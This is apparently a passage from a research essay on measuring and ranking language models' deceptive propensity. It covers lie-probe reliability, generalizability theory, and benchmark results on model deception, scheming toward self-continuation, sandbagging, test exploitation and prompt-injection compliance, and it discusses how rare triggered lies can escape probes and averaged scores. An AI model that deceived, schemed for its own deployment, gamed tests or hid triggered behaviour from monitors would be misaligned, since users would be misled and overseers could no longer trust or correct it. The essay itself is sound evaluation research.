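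Comparing unrelated models is harder. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, mapped 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They had a language model rate each trait in the text from 0 to 100, with and without that trait's vector added, rather than comparing raw activations. Of 19 general traits, they could strengthen 16 in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. They couldn't extract a vector for evil from gpt-oss-20b in the usual way because the model refused to write the examples, though a vector from a fine-tuned variant worked. Lie detectors that learn from a model's own lies can have the same problem. Cooney and colleagues had to leave out one planned model organism because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data. Such a detector may therefore be hardest to build for a model that rarely lies.

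Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, address the missing unit more directly. They measure where a model's neutral responses fall between its responses when told to show a trait and its responses when told to avoid it. The scale runs from 0 at one of these anchors to 1 at the other, so multiplying all the activations by ten would not change the result. On the Big Five personality traits, their estimates were much more stable than questionnaire scores when the wording changed, though stable estimates can still be wrong.

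The same idea would work with lie-probe scores:

position = (averaged score − honest anchor) / (lying anchor − honest anchor)

Suppose one model's scores average −2 when it is told to be honest, 6 when it is told to lie and 0 on the test. A second model's scores average 0.5, 2.5 and 1. The raw test averages differ, but each is a quarter of the way from that model's honest average to its lying average.

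This is the previous section's formula for the lying rate, with prompted responses in place of the model's actual lies and honest statements. It gives the right rate only if the prompted responses score the same, on average, as the ones they replace. There is good reason to doubt this for the lying anchor, because Kumar's probe reacted to instructions to lie even when the model told the truth. The anchor may therefore measure that reaction, which could differ between two models that lie equally often.

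## Which kinds of averaging make a score reliable

Even when two models' averages are on a common scale, their order might reverse if the measurement is repeated with different test prompts or with a probe trained on different prompts. An average is reliable to the extent that such choices don't affect how the models compare. Averaging over more prompts can help, but only if the researchers vary whatever is causing the order to change. Psychologists have argued about the same problem since the 1920s, when two of them tested thousands of children for dishonesty.

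### Children who cheat

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, at Teachers College, Columbia University, published *Studies in Deceit* in 1928. Fairchild (2006) describes their methods in a doctoral dissertation. The main study covered 10,865 pupils, who each spent about four hours on the tests. The full set of tests offered 29 opportunities to cheat (22 in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework), three opportunities to steal, and 46 questions that a child could answer falsely.

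In one test, pupils chose the meanings of words, and the researchers copied the answers before handing the papers back with an answer key. The pupils then marked their own work, and the researchers used the copies to see who had improved their answers. In another, children had to complete a puzzle with their eyes closed. For one wooden block puzzle, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, the researchers gave each child a box of puzzles with a dime inside, and numbered the boxes to tell who had kept the coin. These methods leave much less doubt about whether a child was dishonest than a lie probe leaves about a model.

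The children were not very consistent across the inquiry's behavioural tests. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) reports an average correlation of about 0.2 between any two tests. A child who cheated in class was only slightly more likely than others to keep the dime. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a unified trait and that a child's conduct depends mostly on the situation. They also wrote that "we do not claim to have measured deception in general".

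Seymour Epstein in 1979, and J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley in 1983, argued that low correlations between single tests are a poor guide to whether people have stable dispositions. Chance affects behavior on any one occasion, and averaging over many tests removes much of its effect. Croom uses this argument against philosophers who cite the 1928 study as evidence that character traits don't exist. Croom contrasts the correlation of 0.2 with correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 for combined tests.

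That contrast is weaker than it looks. Croom's main example is a rise from 0.23 to 0.61 for altruism, but the 0.23 is the correlation between one test of altruism and another, while the 0.61 is the correlation between children's total score on such tests and their reputation. The second correlation is good evidence that the combined score agrees with other people's opinion of a child, but it doesn't show how well one set of tests would agree with another, and it doesn't concern honesty.

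### What combining tests can do

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain from combining tests. William Brown, in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities* (1910), and Charles Spearman published it separately in the same year. If r is the average correlation between single tests and k is the number of tests, the reliability of their average is

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

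For nine tests that correlate at 0.2, this is 1.8 / 2.6, or about 0.69. We would therefore expect the children's averages on those nine tests to correlate at about 0.69 with their averages on nine others of the same sort. Sixteen tests would raise the correlation to 0.8, a common target.

So the two sides of the argument are compatible. An average over nine tests gives a fairly stable ranking of the children, but its correlation with any single new test would be only 0.37, so it would be a poor guide to whether a particular child will cheat in a particular situation. Averaged scores for language models could also give a fairly stable ranking but be a poor guide to whether a particular model will deceive in a particular situation.

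The formula can also be written as

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

Here r is the share of a single test's variance that all the tests have in common. Averaging more tests shrinks the rest, which can come from chance or from habits specific to one situation. These two sources behave differently when researchers repeat a test.

Suppose that 20% of the variance in a single test reflects a general tendency to be dishonest, 50% reflects how each child reacts to that particular test, and 30% is chance. Averaging 100 repeats of the same test would remove nearly all of the chance variance, but none of the variance from reactions to that test. As a measure of the general tendency, the average would have a reliability of only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.003), or 0.28, compared with 0.69 for the average of nine different tests taken once each. Yet the averages from two sets of 100 repeats would have a correlation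 above 0.99, so a researcher who checked reliability only by repeating the test would think the measurement was excellent.

An averaged lie-probe score can have the same problem if researchers use thousands of different test prompts but score them all with a probe trained on one pair of instructions. The effect of that choice of probe on the model's score stays in the average no matter how many prompts they add.

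### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends this reasoning to several choices at once. It treats each choice in the design of a measurement as a facet, and estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from each facet, from the thing being measured, and from their interactions. If researchers score every model with every probe on every test prompt, they can write each score as

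score = overall mean + model + probe + prompt + (model × probe) + (model × prompt) + (probe × prompt) + remainder

The term for the probe alone doesn't affect a ranking. If one probe scores every model two points higher than another probe does, the models stay in the same order. The interaction between model and probe makes a ranking less reliable, because it means that one probe raises model A's score relative to model B's and another lowers it.

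The generalizability coefficient measures how well the design separates the models:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(k·n))

In this formula, σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mp is the variance from the interaction of model and probe, σ²_mi is the variance from the interaction of model and test prompt, and σ²_res is the remaining variance that affects comparisons between models. The score is averaged over k probes and n test prompts. A coefficient near 1 means that new probes and prompts would give almost the same differences between models, and a coefficient near 0 means that the differences depend almost entirely on which probes and prompts the researchers used. With a single facet (only probes or only prompts), the formula reduces to Spearman–Brown.

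Suppose the variance between models is 1, the variance from the interaction between model and probe is 2, the variance from the interaction between model and test prompt is 20, and the remaining variance is 40. One probe and 100 test prompts give a reliability coefficient of 0.28. Increasing the number of prompts to 10,000 raises it only to 0.33, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the variance from the probe interaction. Using ten probes on the original 100 prompts raises it to 0.69 and requires a tenth as many scores as using one probe on 10,000 prompts. The prompt interaction adds ten times as much variance to a single score as the probe interaction, but with one probe and 100 prompts, most of the error in the average comes from the probe because the scores are averaged only over prompts.

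### A variance study of evaluation awareness

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (August 2026) applied this theory to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that somebody is testing it. The study didn't measure lying, but its probes are built much like the Apollo probe. Researchers average a model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, do the same for prompts that describe ordinary use, and take the difference between the two means as a direction.

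Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and crossed them to make 36 pairs, with the same task text inside every prompt. The main analysis used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested each direction on 400 items labelled as tests or ordinary use. The score for a model was

max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

so 0 means that the direction doesn't separate the two kinds of item at any layer, and 0.5 means that it separates them perfectly at some layer. Other researchers had compared such scores between models and asked whether awareness grows with size.

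The answer depended on the pair of prompts. The three rows below use the same evaluation prompt, about an oversight team watching the session, and differ only in the ordinary-use prompt.

| Prompt for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| A production service answering requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 |
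| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 |

A researcher using the first prompt would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, but the third prompt makes the smallest model look the most aware. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. The largest model scored highest with 14 of the pairs and the smallest with 11. Two earlier studies reported relationships of opposite sign, and both results fall within this range of correlations.

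Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. For the usual study, with one pair of prompts and one sample of test items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that the interaction between model and prompt pair had more than 40 times the variance of the differences between models. Unlimited pairs of prompts, with the same number of items, would raise it to 0.541. That is still well short of 0.8, because the models also reacted differently to the test items.

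These coefficients apply to comparisons between models. Judging whether one model's score is above a fixed limit is even harder, because a prompt pair that raises every model's score equally can change that result without changing the comparisons. Noël's coefficient for judging scores against a fixed limit was 0.014.

Because the study covered only four models, the correlations with size could have been noise. To check, Noël split the test items in half at random 20 times and calculated the relationship with size separately in each half. The slopes for the 36 pairs of prompts correlated at 0.776 between halves, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to 0.874 for the full set of items. Each pair therefore produced a stable result, but the results for different pairs contradicted one another. Comparing halves is the usual check on reliability, and it would have made any one of these probes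 look trustworthy.

The directions themselves show the same pattern. Noël compared them in ten models from four families using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions built from the same pair of prompts with different task texts had a similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different pairs averaged 0.37. A single task text recovered a pair's direction almost exactly (0.99), so collecting more examples for the same two prompts would have changed very little.

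### How many prompts, and which other choices

Noël estimates that about nine pairs of prompts would bring the coefficient to 0.8 if the models differed as much as earlier published scores suggest. But those scores came from single pairs, and they spanned 0.102 across the four Qwen2.5 models, while the averages over all 36 pairs spanned only 0.023. With the smaller differences Noël measured, no number of pairs would bring the coefficient to 0.8 without more test items.

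Treating the pairs as independent also makes the measurement look more reliable than it is. The 36 pairs contain only six evaluation prompts, so a prompt that favours a particular model does so in six pairs. Averaged over the whole design, the coefficient was 0.629 when Noël treated the pairs as 36 separate draws and 0.257 when the analysis accounted for the shared prompts. The second analysis raises the requirement from nine pairs to 56 evaluation prompts. In these models, the evaluation prompts seemed to cause more of the instability than the ordinary-use prompts, but with only six of each, the estimate of how much more is very uncertain.

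Technical choices that papers often leave out also had a large effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit a published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. When Noël required the result to hold across versions, the coefficient fell from 0.526 to 0.041. Researchers who copy a method from its description may therefore rank models differently than its inventors would, even with the same prompts and test items.

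### Other model families and the study's limits

Noël repeated the crossed design on Qwen3, using two prompt formats, and on OLMo-2, which comes from a different developer. To make the results comparable, the table includes a new analysis of Qwen2.5, which gave a coefficient of 0.012 instead of the main result of 0.018.

| Models | Sizes | Variance due to the model | Coefficient | Model–prompt interaction ÷ model–item interaction |
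|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3, thinking format | 6 | 2.3% | 0.053 | 9.1 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

In every row, the prompt pairs disturbed the comparison more than the test items did, and the coefficient was far below 0.8, but the amounts vary a lot. By the same formula, about ten pairs would be enough to reach 0.8 on OLMo-2. The score rose with model size for 83% of the pairs on OLMo-2, compared with 58% on Qwen2.5. Each family has only four to six models, so none of these figures is precise, and Noël doesn't treat the differences between families as a finding.

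Noël's 36 pairs were also designed, not sampled from the prompts that researchers write. If researchers tend to use similar wording, two studies would typically disagree less than two of Noël's pairs do. The two published results of opposite sign suggest that researchers' prompts vary enough to matter, but those studies also tested different models, so we can't be certain that the prompts caused the disagreement.

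More seriously, the items may not measure evaluation awareness at all. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two kinds of item apart with an AUROC of 0.993, because most of the "test" items were multiple-choice questions and the others were ordinary requests. Noël also rebuilt one earlier study's directions using scrambled labels, which carried no information about evaluation, and the directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. If the score mostly reflects the format of the text, that would help explain why so little of its variance comes from differences between models. Some of the unreliability could therefore be due to this set of items.

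The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. Four sizes of one model family may differ little in evaluation awareness, and then even a good instrument would have a low coefficient. In Noël's analysis of seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing families with a single pair of prompts was 0.00002. Adding SmolLM2, a family of three small models, raised it to 0.640. The families became easier to tell apart because the new models were smaller than the others, but the measurement had not improved, and Noël declines to report the higher figure as a reliability.

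### What would carry over to lie probes

The arithmetic applies to any score, so when two lie probes rank models differently, adding test prompts can't resolve the difference. There is reason to expect this, because the choice of instructions had by far the largest effect on how well Natarajan and colleagues' probes worked. But they tested only one model, so we can't tell from their result whether changing the instructions would shift all models' scores equally, which would preserve the ranking, or favour some models over others. Cooney and colleagues applied one recipe for the Apollo probe to 31 models. Estimating the coefficient requires testing several models with each of several sets of instructions, which neither study did.

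Noël's figures themselves shouldn't be applied to averaged lie-probe scores, because they measure how well a direction separates labelled items, not how high a model's own responses score. Raw averages also depend on each probe's scale and constant, so the interaction between model and probe could be even larger. But models can differ greatly in how often they lie, as they did on MASK, and real differences of that size would raise the coefficient. Probes trained on varied examples, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' were, may also depend less on any one wording.

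A comparable study of lie probes would test every combination of at least four factors: models, instructions to be honest, instructions to deceive, and test prompts. A probe has to be trained on each model's own activations, so using "the same probe" across models would mean using the same training prompts and procedure, then putting the scores on a common scale by one of the methods in the previous section. Lie probes score what a model writes, whereas Noël's directions scored fixed text, so the study would also need several responses from each model to each prompt to separate random variation in sampling from the model's consistent reaction to that prompt. The study should also vary the control conversations, since replacing them was enough to clear Maple of suspicion in the sandbagging audit.

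The test prompts should come from several types of context, and each prompt's type should be recorded. If a model lies to customers but not to colleagues, the formula counts that difference as error, although it may be a real and important fact about the model.

Most of this would take little compute once the models had written their responses, because researchers can store the activations and score them with every probe. Adding more models would take more compute but is just as necessary, because four or five are too few to estimate the variance between them.

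Some of the models should also have known lying rates, because an average can be consistent and still wrong. If every training pair uses an instruction to lie, averaging over 50 wordings removes the peculiarities of each one but keeps their shared reaction to such instructions. Kumar found this kind of recurring error. The coefficient would rise whether the consistent part of the score reflected lying or only that reaction. Comparing the averages with known rates would show whether the consistent part is related to lying.

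A team that can't run the full design could train ten probes with different instructions and publish each probe's ranking of the models. Kendall's W summarises how well the rankings agree without estimating variance, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For Noël's four Qwen2.5 models and 36 pairs, W was 0.066, against a typical 0.740 in simulated studies of the same shape where the models really differed.

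## How the choice of contexts changes which model looks worse

Two models can swap places in a ranking because somebody changed the mix of test prompts, even if the probe never makes a mistake. Suppose model A lies in 40% of its responses to users who press it to say something false, and in 1% of its ordinary responses. Model B lies in 15% and 5%. If w is the share of pressured contexts in the test, the lying rates are

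A: 1% + w × 39%

B: 5% + w × 10%

The two rates are equal when pressured contexts make up 4/29 of the weight (w ≈ 13.8%), and A ranks worse only above that share. At 5%, A lies in about 3% of its responses and B in 5.5%. At 50%, A lies in 20.5% and B in 10%. A would look much worse on a benchmark built entirely from pressured prompts, such as MASK, but B would probably look worse in a sample of everyday requests.

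The crossing point is an estimate that depends heavily on the rates measured in ordinary contexts, where the models differ by only 4 points. If the pressured rates are exact and researchers measure the ordinary rates from 200 responses per model, two standard errors in either direction put the crossing point anywhere from about 2% to 23%. With 5,000 responses per model, the range narrows to 12–16%. Extra testing can therefore be most useful on the ordinary prompts, even though most of the lies in the data come from the pressured ones.

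### Rankings that hold under every weighting

With any number of contexts, the difference between the two models' lying rates is

π(A, D) − π(B, D) = Σ_c D(c) · [P(A lies | c) − P(B lies | c)]

If A lies at least as often as B in every context, A's weighted average can't be lower than B's, so no choice of weights can make A look better. If A lies more than B in one context and less in another, A looks worse when all the weight is on the first context, and moving that weight to the second reverses the ranking. A ranking therefore holds under every weighting only if one model lies at least as often as the other in every context, a condition decision theorists call dominance.

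This condition assumes that both models are used in the same mix of contexts. They may not be, since people who want a misleading press statement may go to the model that will write one. If the mixes can differ, the ranking is guaranteed to hold only if the worse model's lowest rate in any context is at least as high as the better model's highest.

### Reversals in measured deception rates

Recent models do cross over in this way. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,532 agent tasks, each in a neutral version and an induced version. The induced version adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed, or a conflict between goals, but keeps the facts and tools the same. The tasks cover tool use, coding, and long workflows in which new information requires the agent to revisit earlier work. The table compares the deception rates of two of the nine models. The last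 column, calculated from those rates, gives the share of induced tasks above which Grok 4.5 looks worse than the other model.

| Tasks | Grok 4.5, neutral | Grok 4.5, induced | Claude Opus 5, neutral | Claude Opus 5, induced | Grok looks worse above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 6.0% | 54.8% | 9.3% | 36.0% | 15% |
| Coding | 4.9% | 40.1% | 20.4% | 64.4% | never |
| Long workflows | 3.1% | 99.6% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 77% |

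The tool-use results have nearly the same crossing point as the invented example. In coding, Claude Opus 5 deceives more in both versions, so it looks worse under any mix of the two.

Most pairs of the nine models show this kind of reversal. One model has the lower rate in all six combinations of task and version in only 5 of the 36 pairs. The order of the other 31 pairs depends on the weight given to each combination. Some of these reversals rest on small gaps that may be due to chance, such as 36.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol against 36.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 in induced tool use. But in 23 pairs, each model is at least five percentage points worse than the other in at least one combination.

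These rates come fairly close to measuring lying, because the agent sees the relevant facts. For example, a tool may report that a file doesn't exist, and a judge then checks whether the agent claims to have downloaded it. However, Xu and colleagues also count misleading omissions and attempts to exploit the coding tests, neither of which requires a false statement. The judge, Claude Fable 5, has the same developer as three of the tested models. Its verdicts matched those of human volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100, but its error rate could still differ between models.

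Even "induced" contexts vary too much to be given a single weight. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only an incentive, it deceived in 58.7% of tool-use tasks. When they added pressure, conflict and opportunity, deception fell to 19.3% and explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that the combined inducements made the manipulation more obvious. So a test with more obviously manipulative prompts could make this model look more honest.

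Dominance does occur, though. *DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 older models in 150 scenarios with no inducement, with a reward or pressure in a single message, and with a reward or pressure over several turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave deceptive responses at most 2.7% of the time in any of these five settings. No other model's rate fell below 28.7% in any setting, so both Claude models meet even the stricter condition. The order of the other models could change between settings. GPT-3.5 deceived more than Qwen2.5-14B with no inducement (56.0% against 31.3%) but less under pressure over several turns (80.0% against 86.9%).

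It is less clear that the Claude models do better because they are more honest. Many of the scenarios give the model a role, such as a salesperson with a reason to exaggerate, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this makes deception hard to distinguish from following instructions. A model that declines to play the role gets a low deception rate. As with other personas, the role may also change what the model believes, a possibility that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises too. Gupta and colleagues also found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the answer.

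Dominance also covers only the contexts tested. In the coding tasks of DecepEval, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had the two highest rates of the nine models. Both are newer than the two models that did so well in DeceptionBench, so the results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a clear lead in one set of contexts will carry over to another.

### Comparisons across different kinds of misbehaviour

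The most striking disagreement between rankings comes from research on unsafe behaviour in general. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet a performance target.

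For the 11 models with complete results, Kendall's W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so the rankings showed no sign of agreement. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of violations on ODCV-Bench (12%), but the planted instructions in AgentDojo succeeded against it every time.

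The four benchmarks measure different things, none of them lying itself, so this result doesn't show that a ranking on one behaviour changes with the context. Ten of the 11 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so its ranking can hardly be compared with the others. Within AgentDojo, where the behaviour stays the same and only the setting changes, the rankings were similar. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was between 0.76 and 0.92 across the banking, Slack, travel and office settings. The study is strong evidence against using a general safety score as a substitute for a deception score, but weak evidence against averaging scores for one behaviour over several settings.

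Panfilov and colleagues made a comparison closer to lying. For nine models that had also taken MASK, they correlated each model's lying rate on MASK with the share of harmful requests it answered with a deliberate fake. The correlation was −0.27 (p = 0.49). Both measures involve false statements, but the fakes keep dangerous information from a user, while most MASK lies help whoever gave the model its task, so it wouldn't be surprising if different models were prone to each. With only nine models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.5 by the usual approximation, so a moderate shared tendency is still possible. The prompt also gave the models arguments for faking, so the result may be a poor guide to how often they fake unprompted.

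To find out which features of a context matter, researchers have to vary them separately. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did this for scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, in 400 agent scenarios. The features varied were a long-term goal (such as ensuring the agent's own continued deployment), pressure, hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring. With none of these, the five models schemed in 22–32% of scenarios. Adding only pressure raised the rate by 2 to 8.5 percentage points, while adding only a goal raised it to between 74% and 81% for the four models with published figures.

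The gap between models also depended on the setup. Given only a goal, OpenAI's o1 schemed in 74.4% of scenarios and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 75.7%. With detailed hints, the rates were 98.0% for o1 and 68.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 29-point difference that a benchmark without hints would not show.

These are rates of scheming, which needn't involve a lie. They are probably too high as estimates for agent work in general, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one of four models had schemed. On a human-labelled sample, the automated monitor used to detect scheming had accuracy and precision of 83.03% and recall of 100%, which is possible only if it flagged every trajectory, including the benign ones. The large differences between setups are more believable than the rates, since the same monitor scored every setup.

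Tests of ability show most clearly that weights alone can change a ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of questions from 54 benchmarks labelled by subject and required skill. The researchers drew 1,000-question test sets in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, and to match the mixes of two existing benchmarks. They repeated this 100 times and scored 15 models. A model's accuracy on the English questions varied by 3.4 points on average between the four mixes, and a model's ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the comparisons between two mixes. The order of 29.5% of model pairs changed between science questions and "art and sports" questions. The study did not measure honesty, but it changed the ranks by changing only the proportions of different kinds of questions, without retraining a model or rewriting a question.

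### Stability at the ends of a ranking

Large differences between models can persist even when the measurement varies a lot. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model label six models' responses to 400 potentially harmful requests, using 12 differently worded prompts for the judge. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Yet the rankings were similar (mean tau 0.89), and DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12 prompts. In the middle of the rankings, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between prompts in 83.6% of the resampled datasets.

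GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2, the two safest models in Zhang's ranking, changed places in about half of the resamples, so the safe end looks less stable than Zhang describes, though Zhang calls both ends stable. More importantly, the study varied how a judge read a fixed set of responses, while a new context can change the responses themselves. It also counted harmful responses, not lies. In DecepEval, DeepSeek V4-Pro had the highest induced rate in tool use, Claude Sonnet 5 in coding and Grok 4.5 in long workflows, so changing the task was enough to change which model ranked worst.

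### Dispositions as if–then profiles

Psychologists who tried to explain the children's inconsistency came to a similar view of people. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that a disposition is a stable pattern of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". Differences in someone's behaviour between situations are then part of their personality rather than noise that hides it. Suppose two children cheat equally often overall, but one cheats only in classwork and the other only in party games. Their averages would be the same, even though a teacher would have good reason to treat them differently.

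*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) suggests studying language models this way, by designing situations and recording how each model responds. Model A's profile would be that it lies 40% of the time when a user presses for a false statement and 1% of the time otherwise. This pattern counts as a disposition only if it recurs with new prompts. Researchers could write two independent sets of prompts for each type of context and check whether both give the same profile. They could then use a generalizability analysis to count a model's consistent reaction to a type of context as signal instead of error.

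DecepEval provides some evidence that models have such profiles. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 range from 9% to 83% across its six combinations, but the two models differ by at most 5.2 percentage points in any one combination. Two closely related models would be unlikely to match so well if the profiles were mostly noise.

Other results suggest that the same types of context may not suit every model. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering makes models more honest in some scenarios, but that these scenarios differ between models. When two models were compared, reasoning helped both in an average of only about 17% of the scenarios where it helped at least one. Paraphrasing a scenario also changed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones, so the parts of a profile where a model lies may be the hardest to reproduce.

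A profile of rates by context type is more useful than a single score to readers who know which situations they care about, because they can look up the relevant rates or apply their own weights. It also needs far more data. If a model lies in 5 of 50 responses in one type of context, the 95% interval for that rate is about 4–21%. With dozens of types, chance alone will make every model look bad in at least one. A single score is more precise and easier to act on, but it reflects only one set of weights. It makes sense to treat the profile as the main result and calculate a single score from it when a decision requires one.

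Honest responses can score higher on a lie probe in some contexts than in others, so a new mix of prompts can change a model's average score even if its lying rate stays the same. This is another reason to keep contexts apart, and it means that a profile of probe scores needs a sample of known honest responses for each type of context.

### Choosing and publishing weights

The weights should depend on the decision the score is meant to inform. A company choosing a customer-service model could use its own logs to estimate how often customers ask for refunds, complain, or press for promises the company can't keep. Changing the weights can change which model is chosen. In BenchHub's test for an English-language legal chatbot, the top model was different from the one that had led on a general mix.

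Even with equal weights, which model looks worse can depend on how researchers divide the contexts. In induced tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 80.6% of tool-use cases and 21.9% of coding cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 36.2% and 68.1%. Weighting tool use and coding equally gives averages of 51.2% for DeepSeek and 52.2% for Claude, so Claude looks slightly worse. If a researcher split tool use into web searches and file operations, with the same rates in both, equal weights on the three categories would give 61.0% for DeepSeek and 46.8% for Claude, making DeepSeek look worse.

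Weights for how often a context occurs should stay separate from weights for how much harm a lie does there. Suppose models A and B each give 10,000 responses, 5% of them under pressure. A tells 200 lies under pressure and 95 elsewhere, while B tells 75 and 475. B lies almost twice as often, but if a lie under pressure does more than about three times as much harm as an ordinary one, A does more harm in total. Lying frequency and total harm are both reasonable to measure, but only the frequency is a propensity to lie. Anyone who combines the two kinds of weight should publish the harm ratings, so that readers who disagree with them can recover the lying rates.

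Developers should fix the weights before they see the results, since a suitable choice of weights can make almost any model look better than its rivals, unless one of them lies less in every type of context. They should publish the final score with the weights, the source of the weights, and the number of responses and lying rate in each type of context. The reporting template in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) would help to define those types. With it, a benchmark's creators state what the deception is about, whether its target is the user, an evaluator or the training process, and whether the incentives to deceive vary.

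They should also report how much the weights could change before the ranking did. If the company in the example believes that 5–10% of its conversations involve pressure, B lies more often throughout that range, so a more exact figure isn't needed. If it believes the share is 10–20%, either model could be the one that lies more often, and a better estimate of the share may help more than further tests of the models. With more than two types of context, they need to check only the most extreme combinations of plausible weights, because the difference between two models is a weighted sum, which is largest and smallest at those extremes.

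When nobody can estimate the weights, one option is to compare each model's rate in its worst context, which is 40% for A and 15% for B. This suits cases where an adversary can choose the context, but it ignores how a model behaves in its other contexts. It also depends on the tests including the worst context, which a sample may miss if that context is rare.

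## How an average hides rare, triggered deception

Suppose model E lies at random in 1% of its responses, whatever the context. Model T lies every time in 1% of contexts and never in the others. Both have a deceptive propensity of 1%, but T is usually more dangerous. A user who doubts an answer from E can ask again and will probably get the truth, whereas T will repeat the lie. Anyone who learns which contexts make T lie can make it lie on demand. If those contexts become common, T's lying rate could rise towards 100%, while E's would stay at 1%.

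As with MASK, one response per prompt isn't enough to tell the two models apart. Replacing the mean with a percentile or the maximum wouldn't help, because the pooled scores have the same distribution for both models as long as the probe scores one model's lies the same way as the other's, and likewise for their honest responses.

Repeating prompts can distinguish the two models. With ten responses to each of 100 prompts, E would tell about ten lies, nearly all on different prompts, while T would tell ten lies on each prompt that belonged to one of its bad contexts. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 prompts would belong to a bad context. Sampling one response to each of 1,000 different prompts is a better way to find unknown bad contexts.

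### How many prompts it takes to meet a trigger

A trigger is a feature of the context that switches a behaviour on. Suppose one appears in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, and the model lies whenever it appears. The chance that a random test of n prompts misses it is

(1 − 0.0001)^n

For 1,000 prompts, this is about 90%. A 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once takes about 30,000 prompts.

The same arithmetic gives a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If n independent prompts produce no lies, the 95% upper limit on the lying rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one lie more than 95% of the time. So 1,000 prompts without a lie show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and 30,000 that it is probably below 0.01%. At a rate of 0.01%, a model that writes a million responses a day would still tell 100 lies a day.

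The rule assumes that researchers detect every lie. A probe that catches 73% of lies would need about 41,000 prompts to give the same assurance as 30,000 with perfect detection. Even if the model never lied, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 300 of 30,000 responses, and researchers would have to establish that all 300 were honest before concluding that they had found no lies.

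The mean score is much less sensitive. Suppose lies score three standard deviations higher than honest responses. One lie in 10,000 then raises the mean by 0.0003 standard deviations. The standard error of the mean is 1/√n, so the shift reaches two standard errors when

2/√n = 0.0003, which gives n ≈ 44 million

By then, the model would have told about 4,400 lies. The calculation also assumes that researchers know exactly what the mean would be without any lies. If they estimate it from an equally large control sample, they need about 89 million responses in each. Even then, they couldn't use the mean to tell the lies apart from anything else that shifted honest scores by 0.0003 standard deviations, such as slightly longer prompts.

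### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary fine-tuning can create triggers by accident. Researchers already knew that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may start behaving badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mixing harmless examples in with the bad ones prevents it.

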